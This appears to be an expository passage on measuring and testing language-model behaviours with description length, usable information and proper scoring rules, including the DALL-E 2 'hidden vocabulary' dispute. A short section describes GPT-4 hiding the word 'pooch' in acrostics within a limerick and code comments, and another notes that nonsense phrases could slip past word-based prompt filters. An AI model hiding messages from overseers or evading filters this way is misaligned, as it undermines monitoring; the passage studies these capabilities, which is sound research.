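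Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 from start to finish, and a program of a single line can print it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly have to contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random. Its entropy is about 0.72 bits per digit, so a good code can shorten it to roughly 7,200 bits. Any regularity makes a description shorter, but the description has to include the regularity itself. The simplest version of the principle therefore chooses the hypothesis $H$ that minimises the sum of two lengths:

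$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Here $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to write down the data using the hypothesis.

For behaviours, Holtzman and colleagues first consider adding up the second cost over every possible input. They reject this because most of the outputs that a model could produce are very improbable, and nobody needs to encode them all. Their final objective uses the average under the input distribution:

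$$\underset{\mathcal{B}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; |C(\mathcal{B})| + \alpha H(Y \mid B)$$

$|C(\mathcal{B})|$ is the length of the rule in a chosen code $C$, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The suggested $\alpha$ is larger where there are many outputs. It can be read as the number of outputs to describe, because the objective is then the average total length of writing down the rule once and using it to write down $\alpha$ outputs.

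On this interpretation, a rule gives a net saving once it has saved more bits than it takes to write. If the loop rule takes 50 bits to write and saves 0.437 bits per output, this happens after 115 outputs. A more detailed rule that takes 400 bits and saves 0.60 bits per output would give a net saving after 667 outputs. Its net saving would exceed the loop rule's only after about 2,150 outputs, when the extra 0.163 bits it saves per output add up to the extra 350 bits it takes to write. The table shows the net saving in bits at three values of $\alpha$.

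| Outputs ($\alpha$) | 50-bit rule | 400-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −340 |
| 1,000 | 387 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 4,320 | 5,600 |

The best rule depends on how it will be used. A researcher who wants a rough guide to a few hundred outputs should prefer a short rule, but a detailed one is better for an operator who handles millions.

The lengths depend on the code. In English, "flag difficult mathematics problems" is a short rule because readers already know what a difficult mathematics problem is. A computer program that recognised such problems from scratch could be millions of bits long. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, so the choice between hypotheses is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". A theorem limits how much the choice of general-purpose programming language matters. The shortest programs for a given sequence in any two of these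 languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the sequence is. But with little data the constant can determine which hypothesis is chosen, and a few hundred bits would be enough to reverse the comparison between these two rules.

### Rules that defeat the formula

Some behaviours score well on these measures without explaining anything. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that runs the model itself and returns its output. If the model is deterministic, this removes all the uncertainty, but they call the behaviour degenerate because it brings nobody closer to understanding the model.

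The length term penalises this rule, though perhaps not enough. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to write down. If it saves 300 bits per output, the total saving exceeds that length after about 370 million outputs. That is a small number for deployed language models, which receive billions of queries a day according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The penalty disappears if the code contains a short command for "run the model", as it might for researchers who can query the model whenever they like.

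Two more degenerate rules follow from the formula, although Holtzman and colleagues don't discuss them. One is "return the prompt". Whoever proposes a behaviour chooses $\mathcal{F}$, so they can choose the set of all prompts and set $\mathcal{B}(x) = x$. This rule predicts nothing, but it takes only a few bits to write and reaches the ceiling exactly, because it returns the prompt itself.

The rule "return the prompt" is also a serious problem for the description-length objective. No rule can have a lower conditional entropy, so any longer rule scores worse, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If "return the prompt" takes 10 bits, for example, the 50-bit loop rule will always rank below it. Taken literally, the objective would reject almost every behaviour worth finding.

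The other degenerate rule is the loop rule with its labels swapped. It returns "no loop" for the 20% of prompts that usually cause loops and "loop" for the remaining 80%. It predicts 6% of outputs correctly, while the correct rule predicts 94%. Yet both rules supply 0.437 bits, because they divide the prompts into the same two groups and mutual information depends only on the groups. *Calibeating* (2022) makes a similar point about forecasting. It splits a forecaster's score into two parts, one of which depends on how the forecasts group the cases and not on the groups' labels, and it notes that this holds for the logarithmic score.

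Both problems arise because $H(Y \mid B)$ assumes an observer who already knows how often each output follows each label, and does not count the information this requires. For the loop rule, the observer needs two numbers, 0.90 and 0.05, and with them can use the swapped labels just as well as the correct ones. For "return the prompt", the observer needs the probability of every output for every possible prompt, which amounts to a complete copy of the model.

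### Charging for the step from label to prediction

One fix is to count this knowledge as part of the rule's length. Voita and Titov (2020) do this for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has inputs and their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can shorten the message by using a model that predicts labels from inputs, but Bob needs the same model to decode it, so the model's length counts too.

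"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" trains probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal state of ELMo, a language model from 2018. It compares this with a control task from earlier work, which gives each distinct word a random tag, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was right for 93.7% of the real tags and 96.3% of the random ones, so by accuracy alone the random tags seemed easier to predict. But describing the tags, with the description of the probe included, took about 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones, because the random tags needed a much more complicated probe.

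Voita and Titov also use a code in which Alice never sends the model. Bob starts without knowing how inputs and labels are related, and learns this from the labels he has already received. If the relationship is quick to learn, the message is short.

The same method deals with "return the prompt". Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob which of 1,000 outputs looped, and Bob has the rule's label for each. He estimates the looping rate separately for each label, starting each estimate at one half. With the loop rule he has two rates to learn. According to Grünwald and Roos, learning a rate from $n$ cases adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant to the message, which is about 9 bits in total for 200 flagged and 800 unflagged outputs. The message takes 50 bits for the rule, 9 for the two rates and 323 for the remaining uncertainty, or 382 in total, compared with about 765 without any rule.

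If the 1,000 prompts are all different, the rule "return the prompt" gives each one a new label. Bob therefore never moves from his starting estimate of one half, and each output takes 1 bit to send. The whole message takes 1,000 bits plus the length of the rule, so the rule that reached the ceiling is now worse than having no rule.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, charge for the whole step at once. They look for a program $P$ that takes the input and returns a probability for each outcome, and they minimise

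$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(Y \mid X)]$$

over all programs that finish within a time limit. Here $Y$ stands for an entire data set of outcomes, so the second term grows with the number of outputs, as it does when $\alpha$ counts them. "Return the prompt" isn't a candidate because a prompt isn't a probability. A time limit below the model's own running time would also exclude "run the model", even in a code where that command is short.

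The repaired formula still depends on the code, and the choice of feature matters more. If $Y$ is the complete text, the best program at a high $\alpha$ will probably be another language model, because most of the bits are in the exact wording. To get a readable rule about loops, the researcher has to apply the formula to $L$ instead.

### Usable information

Another repair is to limit what the observer can do with a prediction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anybody else. Shannon's theory, which defines entropy and mutual information, does not distinguish between these two readers.

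Xu and colleagues therefore choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. They define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average cost that any method in the set achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[B](L)]$$

$f[B](L)$ is the probability that method $f$ gives to what actually happened, after seeing $B$. Usable information is the reduction in this cost compared with an observer who sees nothing:

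$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to L) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(L) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid B)$$

The definition also requires that the observer can always ignore $B$, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

A person who can't tell from a prompt whether the model will loop, and so puts the chance at 22% every time, gets no usable information from the prompt, even though it carries 0.640 bits in Shannon's sense. They get none from "Return the prompt" either. The loop rule gives them 0.437 bits if they know the two looping rates.

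Measured by ordinary mutual information, the flag of any behaviour adds nothing for somebody who also has the prompt, because the prompt already determines the flag. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one variable adds beyond another. By this measure, the flag adds the full 0.437 bits for the person in the example. This fits the common experience of learning something about a prompt one has already read.

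Xu and colleagues say their measure violates the data processing inequality, because decrypting a message increases its usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing only makes existing information easier to use. For behaviours, the difference is mostly wording. A flag can be more usable than the prompt it comes from, but the ceiling of 0.640 bits still holds for any observer who knows the overall looping rate. Such an observer starts with 0.760 bits of uncertainty, and no method can remove the 0.120 bits that come from sampling.

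The number of bits now depends on both the rule and the observer. An engineer who has read thousands of looping outputs may gain nothing from a flag that helps a newcomer. A flag can also mislead any observer in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that usable information can be negative for an individual example, when the observer would have done better to ignore the input. In the loop example, flagging a prompt saves 2.03 bits if the prompt does cause a loop and adds 2.96 if it doesn't. The average is positive because the first case is much more common.

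A rule with swapped labels can still supply usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes reading "loop" as "no loop" and vice versa, the swapped rule again supplies 0.437 bits. It supplies none only if the observer must either take the labels at face value or ignore them.

### Scoring the predictions

The most direct way to catch swapped labels is to have the rule state a probability and compare it with what happens. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review the methods for this in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The logarithmic score is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, written as 1 or 0. A lower score is better on both measures.

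Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. For the logarithmic score this takes one line to check. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

$$-q \log_2 p - (1-q) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to the forecast $p$ is zero only where $q/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$, that is, where $p$ equals the true frequency $q$. For example, if the model loops on 90% of flagged prompts, a forecast of 0.90 has an expected log loss of 0.469 bits. A forecast of 0.99 has a higher expected loss, 0.677 bits, because it incurs a large loss on the 10% of prompts where the model doesn't loop.

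*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows how to take the expected score of any such forecast apart:

$$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

With the logarithmic score, the uncertainty is $H(L)$, and the resolution is the mutual information between the forecasts and the outcomes. The reliability term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecast. The table applies this decomposition, in bits, to four versions of the loop rule.

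| Forecast if flagged | Forecast if unflagged | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.760 | 0.437 | 0 | 0.323 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.437 | 0.030 | 0.353 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.760 | 0.437 | 2.987 | 3.310 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.760 | 0 | 0 | 0.760 |

Mutual information is the same for the first three rows, but the swapped rule in the third row scores far worse than always giving 0.22. "Return the prompt" has no score until someone turns the prompt into a probability.

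*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) extends this to several levels of information, such as the flag and the full prompt. For the forecasts of 0.80 and 0.10, the score of 0.353 bits consists of 0.030 from badly stated probabilities, 0.203 from information in the prompt that the flag leaves out, and 0.120 from random sampling. Correcting the two probabilities would remove the 0.030 bits, but reducing the 0.203 would take a different rule.

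The choice of score matters when all the available rules are imperfect. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) notes that strictly proper scores can then rank the same forecasts differently, and recommends always including the logarithmic score because it translates directly into probabilities and bits. Suppose an output pattern occurs in 1% of outputs. One rule always gives it a probability of 0, and another always gives it 0.15. The first rule has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.010 against about 0.030. But its logarithmic score is infinite, because it ruled out something that happened, while the second rule's is about 0.26 bits. Somebody who worries about rare failures would probably prefer the logarithmic score's ranking.

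A length penalty is still needed alongside the score, because a rule that runs the model a thousand times on a prompt and reports the share of runs that loop would score close to the best possible 0.120 bits without explaining anything.

### Rare outputs

None of these repairs makes a rare output pattern count for much. A behaviour can't supply more information about a feature than the feature's entropy, and rare features have very little. For a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, the entropy is

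$$-10^{-5}\log_2 10^{-5} - (1 - 10^{-5})\log_2(1 - 10^{-5}) \approx 0.00018 \text{ bits}$$

Even a perfect prediction of this pattern supplies less than 0.0002 bits. The amount is the same whether the pattern is a misspelt word or instructions for making a poison. By comparison, if half of all responses began with "Sure", a rule that perfectly predicted which ones did would supply 1 bit, more than 5,000 times as much.

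A large $\alpha$ helps only in part. A perfect 50-bit rule for the rare pattern would save as many bits as it takes to state after about 277,000 outputs, in which the pattern would occur about three times. Over a billion outputs, it would save about 180,000 bits. The rare rule would therefore eventually be worth adding to a researcher's list of rules, but almost any common regularity would be a better choice for the single rule to look for first.

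Jones and colleagues show that rare patterns matter in practice because tests before a model's release typically use only hundreds or thousands of prompts. If a pattern occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a test of 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing it, while a billion outputs would contain about 10,000 cases.

Jones and colleagues estimate, for each prompt, the probability that the output will show the unwanted pattern, which they call the elicitation probability. It is a behaviour in the formal sense, but they look at the most dangerous prompts instead of averaging over all of them. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and find that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict the highest probability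 in a much larger set of prompts.

Forecasts of misuse that used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, and a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in real use. Even so, it gives a usable estimate of the risk from a few dangerous prompts, which mutual information hardly reflects because it averages them with thousands of harmless ones.

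A researcher who wants to keep using mutual information can instead change the input distribution, by building a test set in which half of the outputs show the rare pattern. The entropy of the feature is then 1 bit, and a rule that catches 99% of cases and gives false alarms on 1% of the other outputs provides 0.92 bits of it. In ordinary use, where the pattern occurs once in 100,000 outputs, only about one in a thousand of the rule's alarms would be correct.

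## The criteria a behaviour must meet

A rule can be short and informative but still be of little use, for instance because nobody knows which prompts it applies to. Holtzman and colleagues leave it to other work to say what makes an explanation useful in general. Their definition and the disputes over particular rules suggest five criteria besides simplicity and informativeness. People should be able to read and check the feature the rule predicts. The rule should also state its scope, outperform a trivial rule, carry over to new contexts, and be refutable by some possible result.

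### A feature that people can read and check

One possible rule is "if the prompt is a question, coordinate 417 of the response's embedding will be above 0.3 with probability 0.9". An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a text. The rule might hold for questions on many subjects and in several languages, and the coordinate might rarely be that high for other prompts. A computer could find out whether the rule is false by checking a thousand responses. But people would learn nothing about the responses from the rule, because nobody knows what coordinate 417 measures.

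A feature can also be readable but hard to check. Everybody understands the prediction that a letter of condolence will sound sincere, but two judges may disagree about the same letter. If a judge mislabels 10% of the outputs that have a feature and 10% of those that don't, a feature that occurs in 90% of outputs will seem to occur in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so a rule that correctly predicts 90% will seem to predict too high a rate. If judges agree no more often than chance, their labels can't show that the rule is wrong.

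### A stated scope

The formal definition requires a behaviour to return a value for every input, so a rule that makes no prediction for some inputs needs an extra value in $\mathcal{F}$ that means "no prediction". Rules in ordinary English often don't make clear whether they predict something for every input. For example, the rule "if an article mentions a surname at least three times, the summary will contain it" uses a feature that is easy to check, and it could predict well in many contexts. But one reader may think it makes no prediction about other articles, while another may think it predicts that their summaries will contain no surname.

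Suppose a researcher tests the rule on 1,000 articles, looking only at the most frequent surname in each. In 300 articles, that surname occurs at least three times, and 270 of their summaries contain it. In another 500, it occurs once or twice, and 210 of their summaries contain it. The other 200 articles have no surnames, and neither do their summaries. For the first reader, the rule made 300 predictions, and 90% of them were right. For the second, it made 1,000, and 76% were right.

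Two numbers describe a rule that is sometimes silent:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{predictions made}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{predictions made}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Raising one usually lowers the other. The table shows what happens if the researcher changes the minimum number of mentions.

| Minimum mentions | Predictions made | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
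|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 97 | 97% | 10% |
| 3 | 300 | 270 | 90% | 30% |
| 1 | 800 | 480 | 60% | 80% |

Lowering the minimum from three to one adds 500 predictions. Only 42% of them are correct, which is not apparent from the overall precision of 60%.

The best minimum depends on how serious mistakes are. If a correct prediction earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the three versions score 94, 240 and 160, so a minimum of three is best. If a wrong prediction loses 10, they score 67, −30 and −2,720, and only the most cautious version is worth using. A precision figure is therefore of little use without a coverage figure, since a researcher can often raise precision by having the rule make no prediction on difficult inputs.

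### Rule sets as scientific theories

A scope can also change as evidence comes in. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a set of rules about a black box as a scientific theory. The theory consists of the rules, a record of all the observations behind them, a procedure for revising them, and documentation. The documentation must state, among other things, when the rules don't cover an input.

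The proposal draws on constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. It holds that science aims at theories that fit what people can observe, and that a theory doesn't have to be true about anything unobservable. Müller and colleagues take this to mean that the rules for a black box must agree with every observation so far, but need not match the computation inside. Accepting a theory means believing that it fits, and committing to use it and revise it when it stops fitting. If several theories fit equally well, researchers may choose the most useful one, for example the simplest.

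Müller and colleagues demonstrate this on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes based on seven measurements. Each of their rules is a box, which gives ranges for up to three measurements and the class the network assigns to any abalone within them. An older explanation method called LIME estimates which measurements mattered most for each decision, and the program then searches only boxes that use those measurements.

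When a new abalone arrives, there are three ways in which the rules can fail:

- If no box uses these measurements yet, the program creates one.
- If boxes exist but the abalone lies outside all of them, the program tries to stretch a box with the right class. If that would conflict with earlier observations, it creates a new box.
- If the abalone lies in a box with the wrong class, the program dissolves the box and distributes its contents among other boxes, old or new.

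Sometimes two abalone have identical values on the chosen measurements but belong to different classes. The program then allows rules with one more measurement and rebuilds the whole set of rules from the stored observations.

After 4,177 abalone, the theory had 20 boxes, and 187 of the abalone (4.5%) had required a revision. The final rules fit every observation, but the revisions guarantee that. The share of abalone that the existing boxes got right without a revision, 95.5%, is more informative.

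Even this figure probably overstates how well the boxes predict. LIME chooses the measurements for the class the network has just returned, by running the network on 5,000 altered copies of each abalone's data. So nobody can apply the boxes without first querying the network, and the choice of measurements may itself reveal the network's decision. The 20 boxes use 16 different sets of measurements, so at least 12 sets have only one box and therefore only one class. For those sets, knowing which measurements LIME picked was enough to know the network's decision for every abalone on record.

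A theory of a generative model that samples its output also should not aim for a perfect fit. The same prompt might cause a loop on one run and not on the next, and the program would treat this as a contradiction that no further measurement could resolve. A version for generative models would have to compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Müller and colleagues tested only the abalone classifier and assume the black box never changes. If its developers retrain it, the theory has to be rebuilt, although the old inputs may still help in choosing which inputs to test.

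### A better record than a trivial rule

Suppose a model falls into a loop in 1% of its responses, and somebody proposes the rule "if the prompt asks for a recipe, the response will not loop". Readers can understand and check this rule, its scope is clear, it could hold in every language, and a large number of looping recipes would refute it. But if it is right 99% of the time, the condition about recipes adds nothing, because predicting no loop for every prompt is also right 99% of the time.

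The comparison takes more care when a rule makes no prediction for many inputs. The surname rule with a minimum of five mentions is right in 97% of the articles it covers. A trivial rule that predicts that every surname will appear in the summary is also right in 97% of those articles, because it makes the same predictions about them. The researcher can see the value of the condition only by looking at the articles it leaves out. With a minimum of three, for example, the surname appears in 90% of summaries when the condition holds, and in 42% when the article mentions the surname only once or twice. People's guesses without any rule are often a harder baseline to beat, but measuring them takes an experiment.

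### New contexts

Suppose a researcher studies a model's summaries of articles from one news agency and finds that they nearly always include the first surname that appears in the article's second sentence. This rule is readable, states its scope, beats simple alternatives and would be easy to refute. But it works because the agency introduces each story's main person in the second sentence. In a court judgment, the second sentence might name a clerk. The rule's scope excludes court judgments, so it makes no false predictions about them, but it describes the agency's house style more than the model's behaviour.

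Holtzman and colleagues want metamodels to generalise beyond the setting they came from, because behaviours that transfer could predict where a model will be useful and where it will fail.

Transfer can involve several kinds of change. In *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models*, Van Deemter (2023) gives the example of a program that captions outdoor photographs well, which could be tested on indoor photographs, in another language, or with captions that serve a different purpose. He also describes a comparison of seven programs that decide how a text should refer to someone, such as by name or with a pronoun. Earlier tests of the neural programs had used texts that he and his co-workers considered too short. On *Wall Street Journal* articles, a program with hand-coded features beat the other six, including three neural networks, which weakened the case for the neural approach.

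The hidden-message example of Holtzman and colleagues shows how to test transfer systematically. What people want to know is whether the model can hide messages while doing other things, so they combine the behaviour with existing tasks:

$$\{\text{hidden messages}\} \times \{\text{poetry}, \text{coding}\}$$

Each pair is a test. Ten behaviours and fifty tasks would give 500 tests, so one new behaviour produces many tests at little cost.

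GPT-4 wrote both the limerick and the Fibonacci function that hide the word "pooch". The first letters of the limerick's five lines spell the word, as do the first letters of the function's five comments (notes that the computer ignores). The first letters of the lines of code spell nothing, so the method of checking has to change with the task. The function also computes the length of its list and checks whether the list is in order, although neither step affects the result. These steps seem to be there only to provide places for the last two letters, so the test also shows how hiding the message adds unnecessary code.

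The examples required "significant human curation", so GPT-4 could not do this reliably in 2023. A rule that predicted success on every such prompt would have failed. If a later model succeeded on 90% of poems and 20% of programs, testing would have shown a limit to the rule's scope without anyone having to guess it in advance.

### A result that would refute the rule

Suppose somebody changes the surname rule to say that the summary will contain any surname that occurs at least three times, unless the person is unimportant to the story. The exception sounds reasonable and leaves the rule's record unchanged, but if nobody defines importance in advance, the rule's defenders can explain any missing surname by calling the person unimportant.

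Rules that state probabilities need a different safeguard, because a single missing surname doesn't refute a probability of 0.9. A researcher can make such a rule refutable by deciding in advance how many failures would lead them to reject it. If the rule is true, about 90 summaries of 100 independent articles should include the surname, and 80 or fewer would include it only about once in 500 such tests. The researcher could therefore commit to rejecting the rule if the surname appears in 80 or fewer summaries.

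#### DALL-E 2's hidden vocabulary

The dispute over DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, began with testable claims and ended with an untestable one. When a prompt asked for a picture containing writing, the writing was often gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022), who could only send prompts and look at the pictures, claimed that this gibberish had meanings for the generator.

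Daras and Dimakis copied gibberish out of a picture and used it as a new prompt. A subtitled picture of two farmers talking about vegetables contained the words "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When used as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase beginning with "Contarra" produced insects and other pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Joining the bird phrase to the insect phrase with "eating" sometimes produced birds eating insects. Daras and Dimakis called their study very preliminary and acknowledged that the method didn't always work and that reliable phrases were hard to find.

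Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied on Twitter that most of the claims were false. He added words to the phrases to test whether their meanings held. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, the insect phrase produced things from the sea when he added "3D render", and grandmothers when he added "cartoons". In another of the original experiments, a picture of whales talking about food had contained gibberish that produced seafood when used as a prompt. IFLScience's *Text to Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language Researcher Claims* reports that when Hilton repeated this experiment, he got "Evve waeles", which he took to be either nonsense or a misspelling of "whales". He conceded, however, that the bird phrase produced birds every time.

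Others explained the behaviour without a hidden vocabulary. Bach (2022) accepted on Twitter that the generator associated the bird phrase with birds, but called the phrase's connection to the writing in the pictures spurious. He argued that the generator assembles letters too imprecisely to spell consistently, and so writes different "secret words" each time. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* noted that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quotes an earlier, similar suggestion from Hilton, who thought random chance more likely. Daras and Dimakis themselves suspected that the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, gave the bird phrase nearly the same numbers as the word "bird".

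Daras answered that the vocabulary was robust in easy prompts and sometimes in neutral ones, but not in hard ones. He added that the phrases amounted to an attack on the system, and that an attack doesn't have to work every time to be a problem.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The rule that the bird phrase produces a bird when it is the whole prompt is a proper behaviour, and even the main critic found that it held. The rule that the insect phrase produces insects in any prompt that contains it is also a behaviour, and Hilton's tests counted strongly against it. But the claim that DALL-E 2 has a hidden vocabulary is more general. At a minimum, it means that some nonsense word $w$ has some meaning $m$ that survives in every context $c$:

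$$\exists w, m \;\; \forall c: \quad P(\text{picture shows } m \mid c \text{ with } w \text{ in it}) \ge t$$

Here $t$ is how reliable a word's effect must be for the word to count as having a meaning. A failed test rules out only one pairing of a word with a meaning, and there are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, so nobody can try them all. Holtzman and colleagues make this point by asking what test could reject the general hypothesis and not just one particular mapping.

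Daras's reply made the claim even harder to refute. If the meanings only have to hold in easy prompts, and nobody has said which prompts are easy, any failure can be blamed on a hard prompt. Testers could have put an ordinary word such as "insects" into the same prompts as a control. If that word produced insects in the "3D render" prompt and the nonsense phrase did not, the difficulty of the prompt would be a poor explanation for the failure.

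The claim also lacked a baseline for how often nonsense strings produce a consistent subject. The generator draws something for any string, and The Conversation warned that people had picked the published pictures from a larger number. If one nonsense string in twenty happened to produce a consistent subject, somebody who tried a hundred would find about five. A few consistent phrases would then be no evidence that the gibberish in pictures was special.

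The method of discovery could have been adapted to test the claim that the gibberish usually reflects the caption. A tester could generate pictures with writing for 100 captions on ten subjects, use the gibberish as prompts, and ask judges who haven't seen the captions to match each new picture to one of the subjects. Guessing would give about 10 matches, so a result near 10 would count heavily against the claim, while 60 would be hard to dismiss. The tester would also have to exclude near-misspellings such as "waeles", which would be expected to produce whales. Hilton's whale experiment was only one trial of this kind, which is too few to settle the matter.

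### When the criteria conflict

The best-supported rule from this dispute is that the bird phrase by itself produces birds. It covers a single prompt that hardly anybody would type. Extending the rule to cover more prompts would probably make it less reliable. Daras and Dimakis found that the phrase sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for different artistic styles.

Van Deemter argues that researchers should expect such conflicts and should not try to reduce explanatory value to a single number. He writes about programs that serve as theories of human language, but a behaviour stands in much the same relation to a generative model's outputs. He distinguishes three dimensions. Performance is how well the theory predicts, including in new contexts. Indirect support is how well it fits with everything else that people know, and parsimony is its simplicity. He connects them through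 Bayes' theorem:

$$P(M \mid D, X) = \frac{P(D \mid M, X)\, P(M \mid X)}{P(D \mid X)}$$

$M$ is the theory, $D$ is the test data and $X$ is everything else known. Performance corresponds to $P(D \mid M, X)$ and indirect support to $P(M \mid X)$. Parsimony corresponds to $P(M)$, the plausibility of the theory before any evidence.

None of the five criteria covers indirect support, although it can outweigh a better predictive record. Suppose one rule predicts loops from the difficulty of the problem, another predicts them from whether the prompt has an even number of letters, and a test's results are 20 times as probable under the second rule. If background knowledge made the first rule 1,000 times as plausible before the test, it is still 50 times as plausible afterwards. The description-length objective of Holtzman and colleagues rewards prediction and simplicity, but it accounts for indirect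 support only if the researcher chooses a code that gives plausible rules shorter descriptions.

Researchers can rarely put a figure on $P(M \mid X)$, and they may disagree about it, so van Deemter's advice can still hold even though the theorem combines everything into one number. One of his examples concerns two programs that choose how to describe an object in a scene, such as "the red ball". One follows from two short equations and assumes that speakers choose their words with perfect efficiency. The other takes about a page to write down and allows for the shortcuts people use. In an experiment, the longer program came closer to human descriptions, so the simpler program was less accurate. Which of the two had more indirect support depended on how rational people are, which is still debated.

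Accuracy and simplicity don't always conflict. The program that did best on the *Wall Street Journal* articles used only the current and earlier sentences, while the neural networks it beat had access to the entire text.

Van Deemter concludes that the weight of each dimension depends on the purpose, and the same is true of coverage, precision and transfer. The bird phrase hardly matters to somebody who wants to know what DALL-E 2 usually draws, but a single nonsense phrase that reliably produced a forbidden picture would matter a great deal to a company that filters prompts by looking for forbidden words, because anyone who knew the phrase could use it repeatedly. However, a rule that uses a feature nobody can check, or that no result could refute, has no reliable score to weigh against anything else.

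## How a behaviour is found and tested

Daras and Dimakis found their bird phrase by looking at DALL-E 2's pictures. Researchers have discovered many other output patterns the same way. Benchmarks help less at this stage because they measure only what their designers thought to test.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Suppose a model summarises news articles well and court judgments badly. A researcher who sees this gap in the scores has a reason to read the summaries of the judgments but, as in the copying example, can't tell from the scores what the model does differently. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a difference between benchmark scores can hint at an unknown behaviour but can't reveal what it is. They compare the problem to working out a bicycle's gears from figures on its performance.

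A high score can also be misleading. In the SNLI benchmark, a program reads two sentences and decides how the second relates to the first, for instance whether it follows. Researchers found that programs could do well reading only the second sentence, so a good score didn't show that a program had compared the two.

Researchers had to read GPT-2's outputs to discover that it would write a summary after "TL;DR", or translate a French sentence if the next line began with "English sentence:". Benchmark scores from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, each trained further on examples of one task, would not have revealed these patterns in the original model, however many tasks researchers tried.

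### Exploring and testing with prompts

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) divide the work of finding and testing a behaviour into two stages. The first is exploratory prompting, in which a researcher tries new prompts and looks for regularities in the outputs. The researcher then runs a prompting study, varying the prompts systematically to test whether a proposed regularity holds.

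One of Holtzman and Tan's examples is the instruction "let's think step by step". Earlier work had shown that models solve more mathematics problems if the prompt contains worked examples of reasoning. Kojima and colleagues then found that adding these five words could have a similar effect. It is easy to test whether the words improve accuracy by giving a model the same problems with and without them. Holtzman and Tan contrast this with prompt engineering, in which people search for wording that works on one task and make no claim about why it works or where else it would.

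Critics object that prompts are brittle, because a trivial change in wording can alter the output drastically. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity is a nuisance for users but useful to researchers, since it shows which parts of a prompt affect the output. The reply is reasonable, but the sensitivity also makes single comparisons risky, because the outputs of two prompts may differ for reasons unrelated to the researcher's hypothesis. A careful study therefore needs many examples of each version, or several edits that should all have the same effect if the hypothesis is right.

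### Shift ciphers and GPT-4

Holtzman and Tan illustrate the two stages with early research on GPT-4. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues explored an early version of the model and reported that it could, among other things, hide messages in stories and write a small 3D game from scratch. These striking single results did not show how far each ability extended.

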